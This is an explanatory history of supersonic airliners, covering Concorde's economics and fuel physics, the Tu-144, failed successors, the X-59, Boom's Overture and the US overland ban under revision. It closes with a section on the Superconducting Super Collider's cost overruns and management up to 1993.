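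In April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), formerly the Federal Aviation Agency, began enforcing a rule that banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States. The ban cannot have caused the cancellations three months earlier, but airlines already expected it. The FAA had proposed the rule in 1970, while Congress was still funding Boeing's supersonic transport.

Other governments were no more welcoming. Edmund Dell, Britain's trade secretary from 1976, asked for a route across southern India, where about 25 million people would have heard the boom. By his account, the Indian government offered to consider it if Britain let Concorde fly supersonically over the United Kingdom. Australia permitted a trial, and Concorde flew between Melbourne and Singapore seven times, but no regular service followed. Concorde had little to offer at subsonic speeds. The American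 airline Braniff flew it subsonically between Washington and Dallas from January 1979 and gave up in June 1980 because the service was unprofitable.

### The fuel cost of flying at Mach 2

Aircraft engineers estimate range with an equation named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet:

R = (V / c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂)

R is the distance flown in cruise and V is the speed. The *specific fuel consumption*, c, is the weight of fuel the engines burn in an hour for each pound of thrust. L/D is the *lift-to-drag ratio*; an aircraft with a ratio of 10 needs one pound of thrust for every ten pounds of weight. W₁ and W₂ are the weights at the start and end of the cruise, and the difference between them is the fuel burned.

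In this equation, a faster aircraft has a longer range if everything else is equal. Concorde flew about 2.4 times as fast as a 747, but its engines burned about 1.9 times as much fuel for each pound of thrust, and its lift-to-drag ratio was lower by a factor of 2.4. Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio, about 7.1, was normal for the time. McLean gives 7.0 to 7.5 for aircraft designed to cruise between Mach 2 and Mach 3.

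Multiplying V/c by L/D gives a distance, K, that combines the efficiency of the engines and the airframe. K is about 8,000 miles for Concorde (1,350 ÷ 1.2 × 7.1) and about 15,100 miles for the first model of the 747 (560 ÷ 0.63 × 17).

Concorde weighed 400,000 pounds at take-off, and half of that was fuel. If it could have burned all of that fuel in cruise, its range would have been about 5,500 miles. Its practical range was around 4,000 miles, because it also had to climb, accelerate and keep fuel in reserve. By the same calculation, a 747 carrying the same share of its weight as fuel would have flown about 10,500 miles.

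To find the fuel for a given trip, the equation can be turned round:

fuel burned = W₁ × (1 − e^(−R/K))

The table applies this to an Atlantic crossing of 3,450 miles, with rounded published figures for both aircraft.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed (miles per hour) | 1,350 | 560 |
| Fuel per pound of thrust per hour (lb) | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.1 | 17 |
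| K (miles) | 8,000 | 15,100 |
| Take-off weight (lb) | 400,000 | 735,000 |
| Fuel for 3,450 miles (lb) | 140,000 | 150,000 |
| Seats | 100 | 366 |
| Fuel per seat (lb) | 1,400 | 410 |

Concorde and the 747 burn almost the same amount of fuel, but the 747 carries more than three times as many people. The calculation favors Concorde because it leaves out the fuel-intensive acceleration to Mach 2 and assumes the 747 is at its maximum take-off weight, which is more than it needed to cross the Atlantic. Even so, Concorde uses about 0.4 pounds of fuel per seat-mile, more than the 0.33 that Laurence Moss had told Congress to expect from Boeing's larger supersonic transport.

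Concorde's margins were also very thin. Its payload was only 25,000 pounds, 6 per cent of its take-off weight. If its lift-to-drag ratio had been 5 per cent lower, the crossing would have taken nearly 6,000 pounds more fuel, equal to almost a quarter of the payload. Nick Gardner, who estimated development costs for the British government, described how one weight increase led to another. When the aircraft grew heavier, it needed bigger wheels to meet runway limits. The wheels no longer fitted inside the wing, so the designers added a bulge, which increased drag. The extra drag required more fuel, the extra fuel required a stronger structure, and the heavier structure required even bigger wheels. Owen reports at least two complete redesigns because of weight, and production costs were about four times the forecast.

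Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. By the figures in the table, each ten-cent rise in the price of a gallon of fuel added about $21 to the cost of a transatlantic seat on Concorde and about $6 on a 747.

### Sixteen aircraft and no more

In early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials concluded that Concorde was not commercially viable. Benn inherited its report when Labour returned to power that March and he became industry secretary. He published the officials' cost figures for options ranging from immediate cancellation to the manufacturers' plan to finish 60 aircraft by the end of 1981.

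Prime Minister Harold Wilson told his French counterpart, Jacques Chirac, that the Cabinet was reconsidering the project, according to a BBC News report on papers released thirty years later. Ministers expected development to cost more than £1 billion and British Airways to spend £26 million a year flying the aircraft. Benn, whose constituency was in Bristol, argued that the public would be much more upset by cancellation than his colleagues believed.

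The treaty was now less of an obstacle. Denza said that by 1974 the government's lawyers thought Britain could defend leaving, since the rise in oil prices and the loss of the options amounted to a fundamental change. Ken Binning, the official who ran the British side, remembered that people still thought a French lawsuit likely. Both may be right, because the French could have sued and lost. In July Wilson met the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and according to Binning they agreed in 15 minutes to finish the 16 aircraft and build no more.

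Britain and France continued with Concorde largely for political reasons. According to Perrier, more than 90 per cent of the French opposed cancellation, and trade unions in both countries campaigned for the aircraft. Limiting production to 16 aircraft made financial sense. The manufacturers hoped to charge about £35 million for each Concorde, but building one cost at least twice that, so every further sale would probably have lost money.

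### Fighting for New York

The promise to stop at 16 made it harder to ask other governments for landing rights, because Binning's negotiators had to explain why a country should open its airports to an airliner whose makers had given up on selling it.

The United States mattered most to Concorde, because the North Atlantic was the only route with enough passengers who would pay for speed. In February 1976, after a public hearing, the transportation secretary William Coleman approved a trial of Concorde flights to Washington and New York for up to 16 months. The federal government owned Dulles Airport near Washington, and flights began there on 24 May. But the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy Airport, had banned Concorde in March.

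The airlines said Concorde could meet Kennedy's noise limit of 112 perceived noise decibels. The Port Authority did not dispute this, but said it was worried about low-frequency noise and how residents would react, and needed more time to study both.

The airlines sued. In May 1977 a federal judge, Milton Pollack, ruled that Coleman's decision overrode the ban. An appeal court reversed him, holding that an airport could refuse an aircraft under a reasonable noise rule that applied equally to everyone. Pollack then found that the Port Authority's long delay in writing such a rule was unreasonable and discriminatory, and this time the appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court turned down the Port Authority's appeal in October, and Concorde began flying to New York on 22 November 1977.

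John McEnery, who later ran the project for the British government, believed that the Port Authority had wanted to lose. Householders near the airport were threatening to sue it over noise, and a court order would protect it. Perrier doubted this because he had met the authority's aviation director two days after the decision and found him "not very enchanted". The expected protests were small. Dell, who was on the first British flight, counted about half a dozen people with placards. In 1978 Coleman's successor made the approval permanent and exempted Concorde from the noise limits for new subsonic jets.

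### Concorde in service, 1976 to 2003

Passenger service had begun in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. Bahrain was meant to be the first stop on a route to Australia. British Airways reached Singapore in December 1977, but the service stopped after three flights when Malaysia objected to Concorde using its airspace. Dell said the Malaysian minister had wanted more landing slots at Heathrow in return. The service resumed later, lost money and closed. By the 1990s Concorde's regular business was flights from London and Paris to New York.

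Estimates of Concorde's cost depend on what they include. The Cabinet approved it in 1962 on an estimate of £150–170 million. Gardner put the final development cost at £1,100 million, and Owen puts the British taxpayer's share of the whole programme at about £880 million. McLean puts the cost to both countries at about $4 billion in 1977, ten times the 1965 estimate. Inflation and the pound's devaluation account for some of the increase, so the true overrun was smaller than these figures suggest.

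Fourteen of the 16 production aircraft went into service, seven with each national airline. British Airways paid £164 million for its first five and a token £1 each for the other two, though the governments are often said to have given the aircraft away. In 1979 the British government wrote off £160 million of the price in exchange for 80 per cent of any surplus Concorde made, but there was none for several years. In 1984 the airline ended the arrangement by paying £16.5 million and taking on the cost of the manufacturers' support.

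The aircraft then began to make an operating profit for British Airways. The airline's managers asked passengers what they thought a ticket cost, found that most guessed too high, and raised the fare to match. They also sold charter flights. The airline no longer had to recover the purchase price of the aircraft, and the profits repaid none of the development cost.

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde caught fire as it took off from Paris and crashed at Gonesse, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Both airlines stopped flying Concorde that summer and resumed in November 2001. Demand was weak by then and maintenance was growing more expensive. Air France retired its aircraft in May 2003 and British Airways in October.

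### The Tu-144

The Soviet aircraft looked much like Concorde but had slightly higher design targets. It was meant to carry 140 passengers 4,000 miles at Mach 2.2. McLean suspects that the Soviet Union built the first prototype partly to fly before Concorde did. The prototype's four engines sat side by side under the fuselage, so the designers had to put the landing gear in the outer wings, where it took up space they needed for fuel. In the production version, they moved the engines outwards and had the landing gear fold into the engine housings, which made room for 40,000 pounds more fuel.

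The engines remained a problem because they were turbofans, which push some of the air around the engine core instead of through it. This saves fuel at lower speeds but produces a slower jet, which gives too little thrust at Mach 2. The Tu-144 therefore needed its afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, for the whole cruise. Concorde used them only for take-off and acceleration. Constant afterburning raises c in Breguet's equation, and range falls in proportion. Jean Rech, an engineer on the French side of Concorde, also criticised the Tu-144's long, heavy air intakes. Soviet engineers had refused to believe that Concorde's intakes, half as long, could work. Rech judged that the engines and intakes left the Tu-144 with about half of Concorde's range.

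On 3 June 1973 a production Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show. The crash killed all six crew members and eight people on the ground. McLean reports that investigators gave no official cause, and that observers believed the pilot had overloaded the structure.

Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, started carrying mail and freight on the Tu-144 at the end of 1975 and passengers on 1 November 1977. It made only 55 passenger flights, all between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, a route of about 2,000 miles that suited an aircraft with half of Concorde's range. On 23 May 1978 a newer version, with engines meant to reduce the aircraft's high fuel consumption, caught fire on a test flight, and two of the crew died in the emergency landing. Aeroflot ended the passenger service within days and never flew passengers on the newer version. The Soviet government closed the programme in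 1983.

In 1985, McLean could report the Tu-144's passenger service only as a rumour, and guessed that the Soviet Union had built eight to ten of the aircraft, but it flew 16. One of them flew again in the 1990s with new engines, making 27 flights for a joint American and Russian research programme, according to the magazine Airways.

The Tu-144 gives reason to doubt explanations that blame Concorde's failure on the Americans. A state airline had to take it, and it had a large country to fly over. It carried passengers for only seven months, even though it did not need American customers, New York landing rights or the consent of people living under its route.

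### Whether the American exit helped or hurt

Concorde's clearest benefit from the American withdrawal came late. An airline normally has to recover the price of a new aircraft quickly, before a better model makes it obsolete. McEnery argued that Concorde had no rival in sight, so British Airways could assume it would not become obsolete and fly it only where it made money. An American SST with more than twice as many seats would have ended that advantage. The lack of a rival helped make 14 aircraft profitable to run, but it did not lead to any more sales.

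The absence of a rival also removed a reason for building Concorde. Its supporters had argued in 1962 that if Britain stayed out, others would take over the market for large airliners. In June 1974, according to Hansard, the Treasury minister Joel Barnett told MPs that British airlines were not expected to buy any other supersonic airliner before 1986. Cancelling Concorde would therefore not lead to imports of foreign replacements. He estimated that going ahead would worsen the balance of payments by about £30 million if only the two national airlines bought the aircraft, and improve it by £10 million if foreign airlines bought five.

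In 1971, *Supersonic flight*, an editorial in New Zealand's The Press, argued that the Americans were "hardly likely" to let a foreign supersonic airliner land after rejecting their own, and that no other route could support a fleet. It was right about the other routes, but Coleman approved the flights to the United States and the federal government backed the airlines in the New York case. NASA had also lent the Concorde team an advanced flight simulator, and the test pilot Peter Baker remembered more American help than opposition.

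Binning thought that Concorde suffered for being foreign. An aircraft that no American company had built was a convenient target for environmental groups with complaints about airports, noise or the ozone layer. An American SST might have given Congress and the New York authorities a reason to be more accommodating. But it would also have been much louder at take-off, which might have strengthened opposition to both aircraft. The noise limits for new subsonic jets date from 1969 and the proposal for the overland ban from 1970, so the vote cannot have caused either.

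The most plausible harm to Concorde from the American withdrawal was the loss of airline options. Owen attributes the options to competitive pressure, meaning that airlines reserved supersonic aircraft in case their rivals did, and he judges that Concorde's doubtful prospects became "even more problematic" once the American project ended. With no Boeing coming, an airline that gave up Concorde had less to fear from its rivals. The others quickly followed Pan Am, which suggests that few of them had wanted the aircraft for its own sake. This is an inference, as the airlines' own reasons in 1973 included delay, debt and the 747. The American withdrawal would also explain only the lost options, since even a full order book would not have changed the fuel bill or the production cost.

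Britain and France also did not use the years without a competitor to develop a more advanced aircraft. The manufacturers had proposed an improved model, Concorde B, with quieter engines and a few hundred miles more range, enough to fly between Frankfurt and New York. The limit of 16 aircraft ended that plan, and neither government paid for an aircraft that would match the speed or size of the cancelled Boeing.

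## Why no faster airliner followed, 1971 to 2026

Since Concorde retired in 2003, every airliner in service has cruised below the speed of sound. Several designers tried to surpass Concorde, and two of their projects came close on paper to the performance of Boeing's cancelled supersonic transport, but none produced a prototype.

Concorde B, which ended when Concorde production was limited to 16 aircraft, would have been no faster than Concorde. Tupolev, the design bureau behind the Tu-144, then worked on a successor, the Tu-244. Its specifications changed over the years, but later versions would have carried 250 to 300 passengers at about Mach 2. The project depended on state money, which ran short after the Soviet Union broke up, and Tupolev dropped it in the early 1990s.

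### NASA's two attempts

NASA continued supersonic research after the American airliner was cancelled. It ran a Supersonic Cruise Research programme from 1971 to 1981 and added a separate engine programme in 1976. McLean describes an unusual arrangement in which manufacturers contributed staff and money that no contract required, and everyone shared results almost at once.

The engine work addressed the conflict between thrust at Mach 2 and quiet at take-off. A *variable-cycle engine* uses valves to send more air around the core at low speed and less at high speed, so the same engine can suit both conditions.

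McLean, a NASA researcher, believed that the two programmes had brought the technology for a competitive and environmentally acceptable airliner "very near at hand". NASA ended both in 1981, when the new Reagan administration was cutting civilian research, and no focused American effort remained. The next attempt suggests that McLean was too optimistic.

In 1990 NASA began its High-Speed Research programme with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. They aimed for an airliner that would carry 300 passengers about 5,750 miles at Mach 2.4, for fares no more than 20 per cent above those of ordinary jets. Flying at Mach 2.4 instead of Mach 2.7 lowered the calculated nose temperature from 260°C to 194°C, which allowed the engineers to consider heat-resistant plastics reinforced with carbon fibre as well as titanium.

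The researchers also wanted measurements from a large aircraft that could hold Mach 2. The United States had none flying, so the American side paid Tupolev to refit a Tu-144 with bomber engines for joint research flights. Between 1996 and 1999, instruments recorded the heating of the skin and structure, the airflow close to the surface and the noise in the cabin. Two NASA pilots flew the aircraft in 1998.

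By then the American airliner was in trouble. Airport noise limits had tightened since 1971, and Concorde's exemption did not extend to a successor. In 1994 the FAA declared that a future supersonic airliner must have no more noise impact on communities than a new subsonic one (*Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, FAA, 2026). Quieter engines are heavier, and a supersonic airliner has little weight to spare. Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas, cut its own spending in 1998 because it expected no saleable aircraft for many years. NASA closed the programme in 1999, after spending well over $1 billion.

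### Weakening the boom

A supersonic aircraft makes a shock wave wherever its shape changes, such as at the nose, cockpit, wings and tail. Stronger shocks travel slightly faster than weaker ones, so they catch up and merge on the long way down. Usually two reach the ground, one from the front of the aircraft and one from the back, and the air pressure jumps as each one passes.

In 1965 McLean showed that on a long enough aircraft the shocks may not finish merging before they reach the ground. Two theorists at Cornell, Richard Seebass and Albert George, worked out which shapes would produce the weakest boom. In 2003 engineers rebuilt the nose of an F-5 fighter to test the theory in flight, and microphones on the ground recorded the flattened pressure wave the theory predicted.

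Lockheed Martin built the X-59 for NASA to apply the idea to a whole aircraft. It is about 30 metres long, and its thin nose accounts for almost a third of that, according to Antena 3's *Supersonicul „silențios” al NASA traversează pentru prima dată SUA* (2026). Because the body widens gradually, the shocks are weak and well spaced, and they should reach the ground before they can merge. The engine sits on top, where the aircraft shields the ground from its noise and shocks. The X-59 has no forward windscreen because one would create another shock, so the pilot sees ahead through cameras and a screen. The pressure on the ground should then rise gently instead of jumping, and the designers expect a thump of about 75 decibels, roughly as loud as a car door closing.

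The X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025, nine years after Lockheed won the contract (FlightGlobal, *NASA reveals details of X-59's first flight, describes programme as 'validation'*, 2025). It passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026. No one could judge its sound on that flight because an F-15 fighter flying alongside made sonic booms of its own, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight*. By September it had reached Mach 1.53, above its intended cruise of Mach 1.4 (El Cronista, *NASA's experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound*, 2026).

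It is too early to know whether the X-59's design works. NASA has not yet measured the noise on the ground, and will do so before it flies the aircraft over towns and asks residents what they heard. Even a quiet X-59 would not prove that an airliner with 230 seats could be quiet too, because the X-59 carries only one pilot and a heavier aircraft needs more length to spread out its shocks.

### Keeping the boom off the ground

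An aircraft of ordinary shape can also avoid a boom on the ground by flying only slightly faster than sound. As a shock wave slants down into the warmer air near the ground, its lower part speeds up and the wave bends upwards. If the aircraft is slow enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Engineers call this *Mach cutoff*.

The condition is that the aircraft's speed over the ground stays below the speed of sound at ground level. With the wind measured at cruising height, that gives:

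highest Mach number ≈ (speed of sound at the ground + headwind) / speed of sound at cruising height

In still air this is 760 / 660, or about Mach 1.15. Blick's *Concorde-Erbe* (2026) gives Mach 1.3 as the limit for Overture, the airliner that the American company Boom Supersonic plans to build. By the formula, Mach 1.3 requires a headwind of about 100 miles per hour. The aircraft's ground speed would still be only 760 miles per hour, so the higher Mach number would not shorten the journey.

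In still air, an aircraft flying at Mach cutoff is about a third faster than an ordinary jet, which cruises at about 560 miles per hour. A 100-mile-per-hour tailwind raises the ordinary jet's ground speed to 660 miles per hour and shrinks the advantage to 15 per cent. The pilot also needs accurate wind and temperature readings along the route, because an error could let the boom reach the ground.

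The method works in tests. NASA measured the sound on the ground during a series of trial flights and found a low rumble comparable to background street noise. Boom repeated the result on 10 February 2025 with its small demonstrator, the XB-1, which had first passed Mach 1 two weeks earlier.

### The American ban under revision

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), he blamed restrictive rules for "ceding leadership to foreign adversaries". The FAA still had to change the rule, though some commentators wrote as if the ban had ended that day. The agency published a proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after the deadline, and took comments until 17 August, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework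 for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). By December it had not issued a final rule, and the ban remained in force.

The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. An operator could fly faster than sound over the United States if it showed the FAA that the boom would raise the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's normal boom. The agency based that figure on NASA's trial flights and on a 1980 study of the faint booms that reached New England from Concordes out at sea.

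Such a rule would do little for an aircraft like the cancelled Boeing, which would have had to slow to about Mach 1.15 over land. It would also exclude an aircraft shaped to soften its boom, like the X-59, if the thump exceeded the limit, because the FAA wants more research on shaping first. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets common aviation standards, does not expect to finish its standard for quiet booms before 2031.

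Manufacturers also need limits for take-off and landing noise, which the FAA has left to a second rule. It does not expect anyone to apply to certify a supersonic airliner based on the first rule alone. The order calls for the final noise standards by June 2027. A bill in Congress would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights whose boom does not reach the ground, but the Senate had not acted on it as of July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

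### Boom's Overture

Overture is to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. At that speed the air at the nose reaches only about 69°C, so the airframe needs no titanium skin. The table compares Overture with earlier designs. Its last column gives seats multiplied by speed, the measure that supporters of the American SST used in 1971, as a share of the Boeing 2707's figure.

| Design | Cruise speed | Seats | Furthest stage | Seats × speed |
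|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 2707 | Mach 2.7 | 230 | Engine tested, no prototype flown | 100% |
| Concorde | Mach 2.05 | 100 | 14 in airline service | 33% |
| NASA and Boeing's 1990s airliner | Mach 2.4 | 300 | Design studies | 116% |
| Overture | Mach 1.7 | 80 | Engine core tested | 22% |

Overture would be slower and smaller than Concorde. Blake Scholl, Boom's founder, presents this as the lesson of the 1960s. In an essay for Big Think (2025), he argues that Congress was right to stop the SST and that supersonic travel should have begun with a 5-to-10-seat business jet. He says the 1973 ban destroyed the market for that jet, and larger and faster aircraft never followed.

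Scholl sells an aircraft that would benefit from the end of the ban. The FAA proposed the ban before Boeing's subsidy ended, so he is wrong to suggest that the United States imposed it to protect its own industry once the subsidy had gone. His point about small jets is stronger. Aerion, another American company, spent years designing a jet for about ten passengers that would fly at Mach 1.4 over the sea and use Mach cutoff over land. It closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money. Removing the ban might have helped Aerion, but its jet would still have been very expensive to develop and would have had few buyers.

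Boom's hardest problem is the engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and the other large manufacturers declined to replace it, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), so Boom is building its own. The core, where the fuel burns, first ran on 21 November 2026, in a deliberately short test. Boom expects to test the complete engine around the middle of 2027. The 2707's complete engine had already run when Congress stopped that project.

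Boom plans to pay for the airliner partly by selling AI data centres gas turbines that share its engine core. In September 2026 it lost the turbines' launch customer, Crusoe, which had ordered 29 for $1.25 billion.

Boom counts 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture from United, American and Japan Airlines, about as many as airlines once reserved for the 2707. The airlines have paid deposits of undisclosed size and can decide whether to buy once the aircraft is ready. Boom officially plans to make its first deliveries in 2029. Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, doubts that date and has put the odds of Overture ever entering service at 50-50, according to UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029*, which draws on Ars Technica. Boom's airliner factory in North Carolina has been mostly idle since it was completed in 2024.

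### How long, and who is closest

The foreign adversaries in Trump's order have no comparable aircraft. Engineers at COMAC, China's state airliner manufacturer, have described a Mach 1.6 concept with a few dozen seats, which they do not expect to fly until around 2049. *Supersonic again*, an opinion piece from the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, says a Chinese demonstrator called the TMS-10 should fly by the end of 2026, but it is weak evidence because it also wrongly says the American ban has been lifted. Japan's space agency flew an unpiloted model at Mach 2 over Australia in 2005 and dropped another from a balloon over Sweden in 2015 to test a quiet shape, but no airliner followed.

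By December 2026, 55 years after Congress abandoned the 2707, no airliner had met its specification and nobody was building one that would. Boom is the closest to resuming supersonic passenger flights, so Concorde's most likely successor is American. That aircraft would fly at less than two-thirds of the 2707's speed and have about a third as many seats.

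## The Superconducting Super Collider, from its proposal to the 1993 vote

American physicists led research with particle accelerators for decades after the Second World War, and in the late 1970s they expected a collider called ISABELLE to keep them ahead. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island began building it in 1978. The collider was designed to collide protons at 0.4 TeV, mainly to find the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In 1981 its superconducting magnets failed before reaching the field the machine needed. Brookhaven's engineers eventually solved the problem, but CERN found both particles first, in 1983.

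The Department of Energy cancelled ISABELLE that July, after spending more than $200 million, on the advice of a panel led by the Stanford physicist Stanley Wojcicki. The panel also recommended building a proton collider of 20 to 40 TeV. Its members later recalled an agonising and nearly even split over ISABELLE, according to the American Institute of Physics history *The ’80s-era transition in US science project politics* (2025). George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, claimed afterwards that he had already settled the matter. Even if he had, the panel's advice helped the department get the decision through Congress. The representative for Brookhaven's district gave way in return for a promise to protect jobs at the laboratory.

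American physicists thus gave up a half-built collider for one with up to a hundred times its energy. RootsWeb's *Superconducting Super Collider (SSC)*, a local-history page that reproduces an official 1994 chronology, traces the idea of a machine with 20 TeV in each beam to international workshops in 1978 and 1979, before the panel met. A Berkeley group led by the Cornell physicist Maury Tigner published a full design in 1986. Reagan approved the project in January 1987, recalling a quarterback's advice to "throw deep".

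### Ten thousand magnets and a new laboratory

The SSC would have accelerated protons in five stages. A linear accelerator and three successively larger circular boosters would have brought them to 2 TeV, about twice the energy of the strongest beam at the time, and the main ring would have raised each beam to 20 TeV. Its tunnel was to hold two rings of magnets, one per beam, cooled to near absolute zero. The design called for about 8,300 *dipole* magnets to bend the beams and 1,700 *quadrupole* magnets to focus them, according to *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

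The dipoles, the magnets that bend the beam, had a field of 6.6 tesla. At that strength a 20 TeV beam needs a bending radius of about 10 km, so the ring needed some 63 km of dipoles. The other 24 km would have held the focusing magnets and the straight sections where the beams would have collided inside the detectors.

The SSC's long ring kept the demands on each magnet modest. Philip Webre, an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, compared the SSC with its alternatives in a 1988 report for the Senate, *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*. He rated the SSC the least risky design because the collider CERN was considering needed magnets just beyond the reach of existing technology.

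The department invited bids for the site and received 43 proposals. In November 1988 it chose Waxahachie, Texas, from seven finalists in seven states. The chalk there was almost ideal for tunnelling, the state could acquire the land easily, and local people welcomed the project. Protesters had met the visiting officials at a rival site near Chicago, beside Fermilab, the main American accelerator laboratory.

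The government had to create a laboratory from scratch in Texas. The historian Michael Riordan and his co-authors estimate that this cost about $2 billion more than building at Fermilab would have. The department's estimates of the difference ranged from $495 million to $1.03 billion, but Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, points out that they left out the value of the experienced staff already at Fermilab.

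### Why 40 TeV

By the early 1980s physicists had a successful theory of particles and forces, the standard model, but its explanation of mass had no experimental support. In the theory, particles get their mass from a field that fills all of space, and finding a particle called the Higgs boson would reveal the field. Nobody knew how heavy the boson was, or whether something else took its place, but theorists knew roughly how high in energy they might have to search. Without a Higgs boson or a substitute, the equations gave probabilities above 100 per cent for some collisions between W bosons at energies somewhat above 1 TeV, so something new had to appear by that energy.

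The designers therefore wanted to see collisions between partons at energies up to 2 TeV. Webre put the usable energy of the SSC at 3 to 4 TeV and of CERN's proposed machine at 1 to 1.5 TeV, so only the SSC could cover the whole range. But Webre thought the interesting range ended at roughly 1 TeV, and told Congress that either collider would have more than enough energy. The scientific case for 40 TeV depended on how much margin physicists wanted in case the particles they were looking for were heavy.

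Riordan argues that the Super Collider's energy of 40 TeV was "mainly a political choice". The Reagan administration wanted to leapfrog the Europeans, and from 1984 CERN planned to put a collider of at least 14 TeV in a tunnel it was already going to dig. An American machine of 20 TeV would have been too close in energy to CERN's to justify a new laboratory.

The collider's planned energy came up for review when the designers found that they needed about $2 billion more to be sure of reaching the planned collision rate. Wolfgang Panofsky, founding director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, proposed saving hundreds of millions of dollars by settling for 35 TeV. In 1990 a panel under his colleague Sidney Drell unanimously rejected the idea. Most physicists said they needed the full energy to be certain of finding the Higgs boson or whatever took its place. Riordan thinks another motive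 was that a lower energy would have encouraged Congress to ask why Americans did not simply join CERN.

The choice of 20 TeV beams did not come from rivalry with CERN's collider, since physicists were discussing them years before CERN chose its next machine. Rivalry better explains the refusal in 1990 to lower the energy. By Riordan's rule of thumb, about a tenth of the collision energy is available to the partons, so a 35 TeV machine would still have reached 3.5 TeV, well above the 2 TeV the designers wanted, though with fewer collisions at the top of the range.

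Accepting 35 TeV might not have saved the project either. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) estimates that a smaller ring could have saved about $2 billion, much more than Riordan's estimate, but the collider would still have cost over $6 billion.

### From $5.3 billion to over $11 billion

The Super Collider's estimated cost a little more than doubled, from $5.3 billion to $11 billion in current dollars, which include the inflation expected before the money was spent. Many accounts exaggerate the increase by starting from $4.4 billion, which Webre shows is the same initial estimate in 1988 dollars. The American Physical Society's *October 1993* attributes the difference between $4.4 billion and $5.3 billion to the cost of detectors, but Webre's breakdown of the lower figure already includes $719 million for them. The fullest account of the estimate's later growth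 is the House testimony of Victor Rezendes, a GAO official, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993).

| Date | Estimate (current dollars) | Main reason for the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | First request to Congress | Rezendes |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Congress delayed construction money | RootsWeb |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | Wider magnets, stronger booster, fuller estimates | Rezendes |
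| June 1993 | Over $11 billion | Costs left out before, slower funding | Rezendes |
| Late 1993 | $11.5 billion | Larger margins for safety and contingencies | APS |

The largest technical change was to the magnets' *aperture*, the width of the bore through which the beam passes. While the boosters filled the main ring, protons would have had to circle it about ten million times over some 50 minutes. Over that many turns, small flaws in the magnetic field can push protons off course until they are lost. The flaws are worst near the magnet's coils and when the field is weak. The designers concluded from computer simulations and experience with HERA, a German collider with similar magnets, that their margin was too small. They widened the bore from the 40 millimetres of the 1986 design to 50, which kept the beam further from the coils. They also raised the energy at which protons entered the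 ring from 1 TeV to 2 TeV, so that the field would be stronger from the start. Both changes made the hardware bigger, and the energy secretary, James Watkins, told Congress to expect an extra $1 to 2 billion in costs.

The 1991 estimate also omitted about $1.2 billion, including $543 million of the detectors' cost, $400 million for running the boosters before the main ring was ready, and the land and infrastructure that Texas was providing. The department told GAO that it had always left such costs out of its accelerator estimates.

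Then the Clinton administration decided to spread construction over three more years, which added at least $1.6 billion to the cost because the laboratory would have to pay staff and overheads for longer while prices rose. The SSC laboratory had calculated that it could never finish on $550 million a year from the federal government, since overheads and inflation would absorb most of the money after 2000. Clinton's budget projected $551 million for 1995 and only slightly more for the next two years, and relied on a large increase from 1998.

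Adding these two items to the $8.25 billion gives just over $11 billion. Nearly half of the rise since 1987 therefore came from costs that the department had not counted and from a delay the government imposed. The rest was real growth in the project. Webre had warned Congress in 1988 that the department's accelerators of the 1980s had overrun by 46 per cent on average. An overrun of that size would have raised the $5.3 billion estimate to $7.7 billion, a figure it passed within three years.

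The completion date slipped as the cost rose. In 1987 the department planned to finish in 1996. In 1991 it planned to finish in 1999, and by 1993 it had moved the date to the end of 2002.

### Physicists, engineers and auditors

The department gave the contract to build and run the SSC to Universities Research Association, a non-profit group of 79 universities. Its physicists had never managed a project this large. According to *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, they were trying to build a machine with over 20 times the energy of any they had built, on an empty site, with a new management team.

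The contract required a system for comparing the work done and money spent with the plan, as was standard for large military projects. The association gave the system low priority and did not produce the first monthly report until December 1992, almost four years after it took the contract. The accounts behind the reports were still inaccurate in June 1993. GAO found that the contractor for the tunnel and buildings was 51 per cent over budget and 19 per cent behind schedule. If that trend continued, the work would end $630 million over its $1.25 billion budget. The department objected that such trends were unreliable so early in the work.

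In 1990 Watkins tried to take control from the physicists by installing Edward Siskin, an engineer who had managed large projects, as general manager. Many of the engineers came from the shrinking defence industry, and their methods clashed with the physicists' habits. In a report on a later panel discussion for the American Physical Society, Raddick cites Thomas Kirk, the laboratory's deputy director during its closure, as saying that the manager in charge of magnet design had no experience with magnets or extreme cold, and that the project's three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another. By Riordan's account, Siskin and a new project manager, John Rees, began to work well together in 1992, but by then the project had lost its reputation in Congress.

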